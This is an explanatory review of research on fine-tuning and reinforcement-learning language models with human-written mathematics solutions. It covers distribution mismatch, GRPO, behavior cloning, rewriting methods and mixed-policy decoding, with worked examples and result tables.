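# Training language models on human reasoning: rewriting, hints and mixed reinforcement learning

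## What is a human reasoning trace, and why is it unlike what a model writes?

A human reasoning trace is a written record of how a person got from a problem to its answer. Most existing traces are worked solutions in mathematics, such as community answers to competition problems, an Olympiad coach's proofs, and textbook derivations. They interest people who train language models because they contain ideas that a model may never find by itself. But people write solutions for other people, so they leave out failed attempts and any steps a competent reader can fill in. Training a model to copy these solutions can make its reasoning worse, so researchers have tried several ways to keep the expert's ideas without the expert's writing style.

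### How a model learns from text

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it gives every possible next token a probability based on the text so far, then draws one. In reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns probabilities to the next action is called a policy, usually written π. A language model is a policy whose actions are tokens. A rollout is one complete attempt at a problem, drawn from the policy. Because the draws are random, two rollouts on the same problem will differ and may reach different answers.

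Researchers therefore often measure a model by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. To estimate it they draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked from the n are all wrong. One success in 128 attempts gives a pass@1 under 1% and a pass@64 of 50%. Real models show gaps of this sort too. Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 100 hard competition-style problems. It scored 4.1% at pass@1 and 41.0% at pass@128.

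Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a collection of example texts and adjusts the model so that each token in them becomes more probable, given the tokens before it. The quantity it minimises is the negative log-likelihood (NLL). For a problem x and a solution s,

NLL(s | x) = − Σₜ log π(sₜ | x, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁)

A token that the model gave a probability of one half adds about 0.7 to a text's negative log-likelihood (NLL), and a token with a probability of one in a thousand adds about 6.9. A high NLL means the model would very rarely have written the text itself. SFT makes the largest updates on the tokens with the lowest probability.

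Text is on-policy if it was sampled from the model being trained, and off-policy if it came from a person or another model. The difference between the training text and the text the model would produce itself is called distribution mismatch, which researchers usually measure with NLL.

### Eight failures teach nothing

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), nobody has to supply a solution. The model makes several rollouts for a problem, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and a rollout earns 1 if they agree and 0 if they do not. Training then makes the successful rollouts more probable and the others less so. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common algorithm for this, scores each rollout against the others from the same problem. That score is the advantage, which *F-GRPO* (2026) gives as

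Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / (σ + ε)

Here Rᵢ is the rollout's reward, R̄ the mean reward of its group, σ the group's standard deviation, and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose the model makes eight rollouts and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right rollout gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one rollout is right, its advantage rises to 2.65. If all eight fail, every reward is 0, the mean is 0, and all eight advantages are 0. The update multiplies each rollout's gradient by its advantage, so the model doesn't change. (The same happens if all eight succeed, but then the model has little left to learn from the problem.) Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, but the advantages are still 0 in these cases.

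It is common for every attempt in a group to fail. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on the public training set DAPO-MATH-17K. Even with 32 attempts per problem, the model found a correct answer to fewer than half of the problems. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compiled a set of Olympiad-level problems on which more than 80% of the groups contained no success at the start of training.

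Qu and colleagues tried several standard remedies to see whether the 4-billion-parameter model could overcome this by itself. They rewarded it for less predictable token choices, and separately loosened the limit on how far one update may reinforce a rare success. Neither change made many more hard problems solvable, and both sharply increased the randomness of the model's output. Mixing 256 easier problems with 256 hard ones brought quick gains on the hard ones at first, but performance on them then levelled off below what training on the hard problems alone achieved. They attributed this to the algorithm's bias towards improving further on problems where it already earns reward.

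Written solutions are useful on hard problems because the model can learn from them without first sampling a correct solution by chance. Yang and colleagues express SFT and reinforcement learning as one update rule, which raises the log-probability of a text in proportion to its reward. The text comes from a recent copy of the model in reinforcement learning and from a fixed collection of correct solutions in SFT. Every solution in that collection counts as a success, so SFT always has a training signal. The drawback is that the text is off-policy, since the model did not generate it.

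### One problem, two ways of writing

Take a small problem: for which primes p is p² + 2 also prime? A person might hand in this.

> If p ≠ 3, then p² ≡ 1 (mod 3), so 3 divides p² + 2. Hence p = 3, and 9 + 2 = 11 is prime.

The notation means that p² leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3. A model that has learned to reason at length would be more likely to write something like the following invented example.

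> Let me try small primes. p = 2 gives 6, which isn't prime. p = 3 gives 11, which is. p = 5 gives 27, which isn't. p = 7 gives 51, which is 3 × 17, so no. Maybe parity explains it? For odd p, p² + 2 is odd, so that rules nothing out. Wait, 6, 27 and 51 are all multiples of 3. Let me check remainders mod 3. If p leaves 1, then p² leaves 1 and p² + 2 leaves 0. If p leaves 2, then p² also leaves 1, so p² + 2 leaves 0. So 3 divides p² + 2 unless p is 3 itself. And p² + 2 is always bigger than 3, so if it's a multiple of 3, it's composite. The answer is p = 3.

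Both are correct. The person's solution leaves out the check of the two remainders, the remark that p² + 2 exceeds 3, and any ideas that led nowhere, and it never backtracks. Its oddest feature, for a model, is that it opens with the number 3. Someone who has tried a few cases on scratch paper can see why, but the problem statement alone does little to favour 3 over 4 or 5, so the model gives that token a low probability. SFT raises the probability anyway, which teaches the model to state the key step before doing the work that would find it. A good model may well guess the 3 on a problem this easy, but the corresponding guess on an Olympiad problem is much harder.

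Mendes and colleagues call such omissions didactic shortcuts. One expert solution in their data assumes that an angle in a diagram is acute, which a reader can see but a model reasoning in text has to establish. When they had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct spell out human solutions to competition problems, the results were about four times as long as the originals.

Human reasoning traces differ from a model's in the order of their steps as well as in what they omit. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (Du, Kisačanin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model finds that angle A of a triangle equals angle B, then that B equals C, and concludes that the triangle is equilateral. People usually write up a solution after they have found it, so they tend to state the conclusion first and then support it.

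*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) contrasts backtracking with linear reasoning, which runs forward without checks. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" mark backtracking, and the first word of a trace can trigger it. Starting with "Okay" reliably led models to write longer traces with more self-checking and to score better on mathematics, but the same habit lowered accuracy on plain factual questions.

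### Polished solutions, spoken thoughts and borrowed traces

A "human solution" is a worked solution or proof by a person, usually written for human readers. It differs from a model's reasoning trace largely because it is a write-up and the trace is a draft. Reasoning models usually write a long private trace and then a short final answer, which looks a good deal like a human solution. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) sorted the steps in the traces and the answers by type. Evaluation made up 18.8% of the steps in the traces and 5.4% in the answers, where recalling facts and applying procedures made up nearly three quarters. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) likewise describes model thinking as branching and only loosely coherent, and the final response as fluent. Researchers can train on a model's draft, but they mostly have only the write-up from people.

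Psychologists can capture the draft by asking people to talk while they work. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, compared 1,346 of these think-aloud records, on 30 problems, with about 192,000 traces from 18 models. The models used nearly every element of reasoning that the people used. The two differed most in traces that ended in a wrong answer. Those human traces became incoherent and contained more remarks about what the speaker did or did not know, while the models' traces stayed highly coherent. Models also tended to start building a solution before they had set out what the problem involved. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) asked models to continue a real learner's spoken thoughts, and its title describes them as "Overly Coherent, Verbose, and Confident". So a raw human draft would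 not match a model's writing either, and very few such drafts exist.

Du and colleagues tried something in between. They asked volunteers, all former competition solvers, to write out their thinking on 50 problems in great detail, and then revised the texts three times. The second version added marked phases, including a "But wait..." at each obstacle. The third began with special cases, a teaching technique, and the fourth put the steps in the order in which someone might discover them. These texts averaged between 2,679 and 3,171 tokens, nearly as long as the model traces in the same study, but were still much worse training material, so the two kinds of text differ in more than length.

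Most experiments avoid the difficulty by using teacher-model traces, which are step-by-step reasoning written by a stronger model such as DeepSeek-R1. These traces are cheap to make and easy to filter. Du and colleagues had QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, attempt each of the 50 problems 512 times and kept one correct attempt per problem. Mendes and colleagues cite a cost of more than $1,000 for a single expert solution to a very hard problem. A teacher-model trace is still off-policy for the student that learns from it, but it already has the form of a long machine draft, so results with such traces are weak evidence about human solutions. The method also can't be used to train the strongest current model, because there is no stronger model to produce the traces.

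### What a copyist does after a mistake

Even if human solutions were perfectly detailed, a model trained on them would see only situations that the expert got into. Once it makes a mistake of its own, it may face a situation that no example covers, choose badly, and move even further from the examples. Roboticists met this problem long before language models. They call SFT on an expert's actions behavior cloning, which is a form of imitation learning. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot's slightly misaligned grasp, which can be enough to start such a series of errors.

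*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much errors can compound when a learner imitates an expert. A learner that errs with probability ε in the situations the expert visits would make Tε errors on average over T steps if errors merely added up. Behavior cloning only guarantees a bound of T²ε, because a first mistake can come at any of T steps and each can spoil up to T steps after it. The paper cites a case from sequence prediction in which the learner builds each output on its own previous one. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a hundred steps, simple addition gives 0.1 expected mistakes, while the formula for that case gives about 4.7.

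*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) points out that language models are in the same position. During SFT, the model predicts each token after a flawless passage from the dataset, but in use it predicts each token after its own text, including any flaws. If a model that has learned from polished solutions writes that p² leaves remainder 2, those solutions contain no examples of how to continue from a false line.

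Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner acts, an expert says what to do in each situation the learner reached, and the learner is trained again with those answers added to the data. If the expert can recover quickly from the learner's errors, the number of mistakes grows only in proportion to the number of steps, T. For mathematics, this would require an expert, such as an Olympiad coach, to keep correcting the model's drafts throughout training.

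Theoretical results differ on how much of this is inevitable because they rest on different assumptions. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without extra assumptions no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth, even if it can query the expert. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the dependence on length can disappear if the learner minimises NLL, the total reward has a fixed range, and the learner's class of policies is manageable and includes the expert's. SFT meets the first condition, and grading the final answer as right or wrong meets the second. The last condition is doubtful because a person's solution rests on scratch work that isn't on the page, and a small model may be unable to produce in one step what took the person many. The guarantee also improves with the number of demonstrations, but collections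 of human solutions to hard problems are small. Mendes and colleagues trained on one set of 417 and another of 669. Imitation can therefore work for long solutions in principle, but the conditions it needs are hard to meet here.

### Inferring what the expert was after

A learner can also try to work out what the expert's actions were for, instead of copying them. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell set out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), infers a reward that would explain the observed behaviour. The learner can then choose its own actions to pursue that reward.

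*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes two basic difficulties: many different rewards fit the same behaviour, and any inference needs a theory of how people act on their goals, which will always be partly wrong. Both cause problems when the expert and learner write differently. A proof may be short because brevity is good or because its author expected a clever reader, and we can't tell which from the text. Cai and colleagues get their reward from a critic, which is the same model in a second role. The critic compares an expert answer with the policy's and tries to pick out the expert's, and the policy gets a reward when the critic picks wrongly. If the two answers differ in length or phrasing, the critic can succeed on style alone, and the policy can then increase its reward by imitating the expert's style.

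### Ways to use a human solution

The simplest way to use a human solution is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the text as written, which leaves its mismatch with the model's writing in place. In rewriting, a model spells out the solution in its own style, but it may take rationalization shortcuts, which are steps that state a result taken from the solution instead of deriving it. A prefix hint gives the model the opening of the solution and lets it continue by itself, so that some rollouts on a hard problem succeed. Mixed reinforcement learning adds the expert's solution to the group of rollouts as though the model had written it. Repair keeps the model's failed attempt up to the first error and uses the solution to correct that step. In self-distillation, a copy of the model that is given the solution guides a copy that works without it. The solution is called privileged information because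 it is available in training but not when the model is used. Where no program can check the answer, inverse reinforcement learning turns the expert's solutions into a reward.

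## What happens when a model is trained directly on human solutions?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on human solutions tends to make a model that already reasons well worse, sometimes much worse. It tends to improve a base model, which has only learned to predict text and has had no training in following instructions, but by less than SFT on another model's solutions would. The two effects may have different causes.

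### A capable model loses ground

Qu and colleagues collected 256 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed to solve in 128 attempts each. The model's developers had already trained it to follow instructions and to work through problems at length. Qu and colleagues then fine-tuned it on full solutions to the 256 problems, some written by people and others by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table gives the results in percent. AIME and HMMT are American mathematics competitions for school students.

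| Training | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@16 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 77.3 | 29.1 | 53.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 81.4 | 31.0 | 63.8 |
| SFT on full solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 33.9 | 64.1 | 24.5 | 48.1 |
| SFT on a solution's opening plus the model's own completion | 5.1 | 24.5 | 38.1 | 77.6 | 30.1 | 50.9 |

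The hard set is also the training set. The model had therefore seen a full solution to each of these problems, and it still solved them in only 2.0% of attempts. Reinforcement learning without any solutions reached 13.6%. On AIME, SFT on full solutions cost the model 14 points at pass@1 and 13 points at pass@16, so it did not just become less consistent. It could no longer solve some problems that it used to solve at least occasionally. (Qu and colleagues describe both SFT runs as preparation for reinforcement learning, and it is unclear whether they took these scores before or after that stage.)

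For the last row, Qu and colleagues gave the untrained model a short opening from the solution, let it continue, and kept a continuation that reached the right answer. They then trained the model on the opening and the continuation together, so it was learning mostly from its own text. This did less damage. They call the result on AIME close to the untrained model's, which is fair at pass@16 but not at pass@1, where the trained model scored 10 points lower.

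### Too random, then too rigid

Yang and colleagues measured how unlikely several kinds of training text were under the same 4-billion-parameter model. Reference solutions had the highest average NLL per token, followed by the output of DeepSeek-R1, then solutions that the small model had rewritten itself with the reference solution in view. Repaired attempts, in which the model had written nearly every token without help, had the lowest. After SFT on each kind of text, pass@k scores rose as NLL fell, in nearly the same order, and the repaired attempts gave the best results. Yang and colleagues note that this correlation may not be causal. Gemini also wrote a reference solution wherever the dataset had none, so the results for reference solutions don't reflect human writing alone.

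They also measured entropy, which describes how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = − Σᵥ π(v | text so far) log π(v | text so far)

The sum runs over every token v in the model's vocabulary. Entropy is 0 if the model assigns all probability to one next token, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. SFT on the unfamiliar texts raised entropy, while SFT on repaired attempts left it roughly unchanged.

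The prime-number problem from the previous section shows why. The person's solution began with "If" and the model's with "Let". Suppose the model begins with "Let" 98% of the time and with "If" 2% of the time, so the entropy of its first token is about 0.10. Partway through SFT on the person's solution, the two words may be equally likely, which raises the entropy to 0.69. After many more updates, the model begins with "If" 98% of the time, and the entropy falls back to about 0.10.

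Stopping early therefore leaves the model too random. It switches between two ways of writing and does neither reliably, so reinforcement learning starts from attempts that rarely succeed. Training for longer removes the randomness, but by then the model has memorised the solutions and lost some of its own habits of reasoning. Its attempts also vary too little for reinforcement learning to choose between them. Both groups describe this dilemma, but they share two authors, a university and a base model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent groups.

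Yang and colleagues found some evidence of memorisation. Their model trained on reference solutions and then with reinforcement learning did better on the training problems than one trained only with reinforcement learning, but it scored below even the untrained model on all four held-out tests. In the full-solution run by Qu and colleagues, training seems more likely to have stopped too early. It made three passes over the data in batches of 128, or about six updates if each problem supplied one solution. The model also scored only 2.0% on the same problems, and it should have scored far higher if it had memorised the solutions.

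Fine-tuning on text that comes mostly from the model itself can cause the opposite problem, narrowing what the model writes. When Qu and colleagues started reinforcement learning from a model fine-tuned on its own completions, its entropy collapsed and stayed low, and it solved virtually no more hard problems than it would have without SFT.

### Base models gain, but by less

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, compared human solutions with synthetic ones from the instruction-trained model Gemma-2-27B-IT. They sampled 64 attempts at each problem, then picked one that reached the right answer and one that did not, where both existed. They fine-tuned three base models separately on the human solutions, the correct synthetic ones and the incorrect synthetic ones. They tested the models on MATH (competition problems), GSM8K (school word problems) and MBPP (short Python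 tasks). The table shows accuracy in percent, and the first column of scores is for each base model before fine-tuning, with four worked examples in its prompt.

| Test | Model | Untrained, four examples | Human | Correct synthetic | Incorrect synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Gemma-2-2B | 17 | 17 | 23 | 19 |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 19 | 22 | 23 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35 | 56 | 52 | 53 |
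| GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 25 | 29 | 38 | 40 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 39 | 58 | 59 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 67 | 70 | 70 | 69 |
| MBPP | Gemma-2-2B | – | 22 | 29 | 26 |
| MBPP | Llama-3.1-8B | – | 40 | 49 | 43 |
| MBPP | Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | 28 | 47 | 45 |

For the Gemma and Llama models, even model-written solutions with wrong answers were better training material than correct human ones. This is plausible because a wrong answer often follows mostly sound work. Chandra and colleagues closely read ten traces with wrong answers and found only minor problems in six. Of ten traces with correct answers, four contained badly flawed reasoning. In one of those four, the model counted the same three cases three times and missed the other six, but still reached the correct total of nine.

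SFT on human solutions did not make these two models worse at mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B solved only 4% of GSM8K without examples in its prompt, and 39% after SFT. But putting four examples in the prompt had the same effect, and both models showed the same pattern on MATH. SFT seems mainly to have helped the models use abilities they already had, perhaps by showing them what an answer should look like.

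Qwen2.5-1.5B is an exception in mathematics. It did best on MATH after training on human solutions, and the source of the training solutions made almost no difference on GSM8K. It already scored 53% on MATH and 69% on GSM8K without any examples, so it had less to gain from the synthetic traces.

Some of the smaller differences in the table mean little. Chandra and colleagues report each model's best test score from any point in training, which inflates the scores in every column, and their MBPP test has only 200 tasks, so a difference of three points is six tasks. However, they repeated the Gemma-2-2B runs on MATH with five random seeds. The averages were 16.2% for human solutions, 18.3% for incorrect synthetic ones and 22.3% for correct synthetic ones, with standard deviations below one point, so at least that ordering is reliable.

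### Answers without reasoning

Reasoning models, unlike base models, write a trace between two special markers before the final answer. Most training data contains only answers, and fine-tuning on it can make the models stop producing the trace. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 2,674 chemistry questions. Each target response was an explanation followed by a result, much like a human solution, though they do not say whether people wrote the explanations. They then tracked how often the models still produced a complete, non-empty trace.

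When Qwen3-8B was trained directly on human solutions, its accuracy on chemistry rose from 28.9% to 54.1%, but the share of its chemistry responses with a valid trace fell from 73.0% to zero. The damage showed in its accuracy on GSM8K, which fell from 95.3% to 79.5% as the share of valid traces fell from 98.4% to 60.2%. When the model did reason, it was right 98.4% of the time. Those may have been the easier problems, but the model could clearly still do arithmetic and had often stopped working the problem out before answering.

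The cause was a formatting detail. Qwen3-8B's standard template represents missing reasoning as an empty block between the two markers, so SFT trained the model to leave the block empty. Twist and colleagues repeated the training with the same data and number of passes, but left the empty block out of the loss, and accuracy on GSM8K stayed at 96.5%. For this model, then, the harm on GSM8K came from the empty block, not from the style, brevity or repetition of the answers. With this fix, however, accuracy on chemistry reached only 42.8%.

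It did not work for every model. Olmo-3-7B fell from 96.5% to 41.4% on GSM8K under its standard format, mostly because its responses ended mid-trace. It scored 74.8% with an empty block in the data, and 64.8% when the loss excluded that block. Llama-R1-8B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, dropped from 85.9% to 70.1% in a run where all its GSM8K responses still contained a valid trace, so something other than lost reasoning must have hurt it. Nemotron-7B barely changed on GSM8K, although it too stopped reasoning on chemistry.

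### Style, missing steps, length or repetition

Human solutions differ from a model's writing in several ways, and most of these experiments change all of them at once. The Python results come closest to isolating style. Chandra and colleagues told the 27-billion-parameter model to return only code, without comments or explanations, so its solutions left out the reasoning, as bare human programs do. Missing steps therefore can't explain why training on the model's correct solutions still led to scores 7 to 19 points higher than training on the human programs. Most of that gap closed when the training data was human programs that the same model had rewritten without changing their logic.

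A stronger model might also write better solutions, whatever their style. To separate the two effects, Chandra and colleagues fine-tuned each base model on correct solutions it had produced itself. On MATH, Llama-3.1-8B reached 23% with its own solutions, 19% with human solutions and 22% with the larger model's, so familiar style could explain the whole gap between human and larger-model solutions. Gemma-2-2B reached 19% with its own solutions, 17% with human solutions and 23% with the larger model's, which leaves most of its gap to be explained by the larger model's better solutions.

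A low NLL is a poor guide to a solution's value for training unless the content is also sound. The same researchers had the 27-billion-parameter model write deliberately absurd solutions with invented formulas. At the start of training, these were about as predictable to Gemma-2-2B as the correct synthetic solutions, with an NLL of 0.59 compared with 0.57. The human solutions had an NLL of 0.86. Yet training on the absurd solutions lowered the model's accuracy on MATH to 8%, half the accuracy it reached with human solutions.

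Some of the unfamiliarity may also come from formatting. The worked GSM8K examples in the paper's prompts repeat each calculation inside double angle brackets, which a model is unlikely to write unprompted. If the human training solutions have this markup too, it would raise their NLL without any difference in reasoning, and the large gaps on GSM8K would be weaker evidence about human reasoning than they appear.

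The effect of length is harder to isolate. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's attempts at the problems Yang and colleagues used averaged nearly 7,000 tokens, and human solutions are usually much shorter. SFT may have taught the model to stop working too soon, a milder version of what happened to Qwen3-8B. Comparing the length of its responses before and after SFT would test this. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the long texts that Du and colleagues' volunteers wrote worked poorly as training material.

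Repetition of a small dataset does not explain the gap in base models. Chandra and colleagues used 594 solutions of each kind for GSM8K and 354 for MBPP, and made ten passes over each set. On MATH, the human set was larger.

A small dataset does seem to matter in capable models. Qu and colleagues drew both of their SFT sets from the same hard problems. On AIME, training on the set with the model's own completions lowered pass@1 by 10 points and did not change pass@16, while training on the full solutions lowered pass@1 by 14 points and pass@16 by 13. Narrow practice may have made the model less consistent, and the unfamiliar text may also have left it unable to solve some problems at all. The two sets also differ in length, so this evidence is only suggestive.

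Yang and colleagues saw a similar effect in a reasoning model with 1.7 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it on complete solutions by Gemini. Reinforcement learning on just 64 problems then sharply lowered its scores on standard tests. With about 1,200 problems, it averaged 27.4%, close to the 27.7% of a model trained without the initial fine-tuning.

The quality of the solutions may matter too. As an example of human writing, Qu and colleagues print a solution from a public collection of Olympiad problems. The task is to find the smallest n for which there is a set of n distinct real numbers, each equal to the sum of k others in the set. The solution gives the answer k + 4, but it never writes down such a set, and it dismisses all smaller values of n in one sentence. A model that copies this solution learns to assert the hard part of the proof instead of proving it, even if the style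 is familiar to the model.

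## How can a human solution be rewritten as the model's own reasoning?

Rewriting a human solution can range from changing only its phrasing to having the model work through the problem again with the solution in its prompt. Rewriting reduces the distribution mismatch, but it can introduce rationalization shortcuts, where the model states a result it has already seen instead of deriving it.

### Changing only the words

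Chandra and colleagues gave Gemma-2-27B-IT the human solutions to the MATH training problems and told it to rewrite them in its own style, keeping the same logical steps. In their example, the paraphrase of a short probability solution keeps every step and is mainly more conversational. Gemma-2-2B scored 20% on MATH after SFT on the paraphrases, compared with 17% after SFT on the originals. Gemma-2-9B scored 37% with the paraphrases, 30% with the originals and 34% with Gemma-2-27B-IT's own correct solutions.

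Familiar wording probably doesn't explain all of this. Under the base model, perplexity fell only from 3.996 to 3.873, a drop of about 0.03 in average NLL per token (the natural log of perplexity). The paraphraser was also much larger than the models that learned from it (a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for Llama-3.1-8B), so it may have made the solutions clearer or filled small gaps, although it was told only to rewrite them. Having each model paraphrase its own training data would remove this problem. Formatting may have helped too. The printed paraphrase ends with the exact phrase that the test prompt requires for a final answer, and the printed human solution does not. Adding the phrase to the human solutions would remove that difference.

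### Starting from the answer alone

A model can also write reasoning without seeing a written solution. In STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, the model sees a problem with its final answer and writes reasoning that leads to that answer. SFT then trains the model on this reasoning, with the answer removed from the prompt. This is usually called rationalization. Mendes and colleagues note that it works on fairly easy datasets such as GSM8K, but when they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on hard AIME problems, it performed worse than before training. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so the model can check its result against the answer but learns very little from it about how to solve the problem.

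Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Like Humans*, directly compared giving a model only the final answer with giving it the answer and a full solution. They tested both during reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B, a base model. When all eight rollouts for a problem fail, the model makes new attempts with one of these kinds of help in its prompt, and four of the new attempts replace failed ones. The solutions came from public datasets and may be partly model-written.

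The model scored 72.6% on 500 MATH problems after training with answers alone, 79.4% after training with full solutions, and 72.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning. On AIME 2025, with eight tries per problem, it solved 6 of the 30 problems after training with answers and 9 after training with solutions. Both kinds of guided attempt had a perplexity close to that of the model's unguided attempts and well below that of the original solutions. They were about equally familiar to the model in style, so the difference in scores probably came from their content. Zhang and colleagues also saw answer-only attempts that reached the right number through faulty reasoning.

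Rewriting worked much better than inserting the original solutions among the rollouts, which gave only 66.0% on the same MATH problems. With 32 tries per problem, however, the two methods were almost equal, at 93.4% and 93.2%. So in this experiment, rewriting mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

### Retelling the solution

In *Mind the Gap*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use the same idea to prepare data for SFT. The model first makes ten attempts at each problem without help. If any are right, one of them becomes the training text. If all ten fail, the model makes ten more attempts, this time with the reference solution and instructions to learn from it and then solve the problem in its own way. If those also fail, the reference solution stays in the training set.

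They applied this to about 48,000 problems from NuminaMath, a public collection of competition problems with solutions from mixed sources. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 60% of the problems unaided and another 24% when shown the solution. The remaining 16% kept their original solutions. The model's average over five mathematics tests was 21.7% before training, 23.2% after SFT on the original solutions and 30.3% after SFT on the new set. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 15.4% before training, 11.4% after SFT on the original solutions and 19.1% after SFT on the new set.

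Much of this gain may have little to do with the reference solutions. On problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved unaided, replacing the reference solution with the model's own raised the average log-probability of the text from −184 to −83. On problems that it solved only with help, the average rose from −281 to −259, so retelling removed just a small part of the mismatch there. These figures appear to be totals for whole solutions, so they also depend on length.

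Zhao and colleagues also tried dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which changes the loss instead of the text. DFT multiplies each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token. A token with a probability of 0.5 keeps half its weight and one with a probability of 0.001 keeps almost none, so the model learns very little from the least probable tokens. On the original solutions, DFT brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 36.6%, more than rewriting achieved with ordinary SFT. Combining DFT with rewriting brought it to 42.0%. DFT reached 38.8% with only the unaided solutions and 38.4% with only the retold ones, so both parts of the rewritten set helped.

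Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, give one reason why retelling changes so little. The model samples the new text with the solution in its prompt, so the text is likely given that prompt but may be unlikely given the problem alone, which is all the model has during SFT and in use. They therefore train a rewriter, using GRPO and a small set of added weights. A rewrite gets no reward unless its final answer is right and DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, judges its reasoning sound. A rewrite that passes both checks gets more reward for being likely given the problem alone and for differing from other rewrites of the same solution.

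The table compares this with plain SFT and with the procedure of Zhao and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues ran with the same answer check and judge. The training solutions came from two public collections, NuminaMath and OpenMathReasoning. Scores are average percentages on mathematics tests and on general exams without mathematics.

| Training | Llama-3.2-1B, maths | Llama-3.2-1B, general | Llama-3.2-3B, maths | Llama-3.2-3B, general | Mistral-7B, maths | Mistral-7B, general |
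|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4 | 27.3 | 18.9 | 45.2 | 10.6 | 40.5 |
| SFT on original solutions | 15.4 | 22.6 | 21.8 | 37.3 | 15.4 | 32.8 |
| SFT after prompted rewriting | 12.9 | 24.4 | 20.3 | 40.4 | 14.6 | 34.4 |
| SFT after trained rewriting | 15.1 | 25.9 | 21.1 | 43.2 | 16.5 | 37.6 |

All three models gained less in mathematics from prompted rewriting than from plain SFT, whereas Zhao and colleagues found the opposite. Both results can be right, because the models, tests and part of the data differ, but they show that rewriting doesn't always help with the subject being taught. The evidence that it protects other abilities is more consistent. Models trained with either kind of rewriting lost less on the general exams than those trained with plain SFT. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward for likely text, the 3-billion-parameter model's general score fell from 43.2%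 to 39.4%.

### Writing alongside a copy that has the solution

Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning (DAIL), a method by Mendes and colleagues, first expands each human solution into a detailed trace, then trains on the traces with a loss designed to discourage unsupported steps. A frozen copy of the model, called the teacher, gets the human solution in its prompt. It starts with the same weights as the student, the copy being trained. The prompt tells the teacher to reason as if solving the problem for the first time, to derive every number from scratch and never to mention the solution.

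For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, sampling traces from the informed copy was enough. This worked less well for Qwen3, a family of models that reason at length. Their traces kept referring to the reference solution despite the instructions, and contained fewer self-corrections than usual. Mendes and colleagues therefore had the student and the informed copy write each trace together, which they call mixed-policy decoding.

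At each position, the student, which sees only the problem and the text so far, proposes a token. If the informed copy gives that token a probability of at least τ, the token stays. Otherwise, the informed copy samples a replacement. The threshold τ was 0.8 in all the main experiments.

Take the prime-number problem again, and suppose the trace so far reads "Wait, 6, 27 and 51 are all". The probabilities below are invented.

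| Student proposes | Informed copy's probability for it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "multiples" | 0.90 | The token stays |
| "of" | 0.99 | The token stays |
| "9" | 0.01 | The informed copy draws instead, and gets "3" with probability 0.97 |
| "." | 0.50 | The informed copy draws instead, and may get "." or "," |

The third row is the useful case, because the informed copy returns the student to the expert's approach. In the last row, the student's proposal was good, but no token could have passed because the informed copy did not strongly favor any token.

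Probabilities add up to 1, so at most one token can reach 0.8. The rule as written therefore gives the student less influence than the name suggests, because it keeps a student's token only where that token is already by far the informed copy's most likely one. This can still remove unwanted phrases. Suppose the informed copy would write "So" 90% of the time and "According", as in "According to the reference solution", 10% of the time. If the student proposes "So" 95% of the time, "According" can appear only in one tenth of the remaining 5% of cases, so its probability falls from 10% to 0.5%.

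Mendes and colleagues tried thresholds up to 0.9999. Correctness improved at 0.99 and above, but the traces then cited the reference solution about as often as traces from the informed copy alone. The team accepted some loss of correctness to get more natural text.

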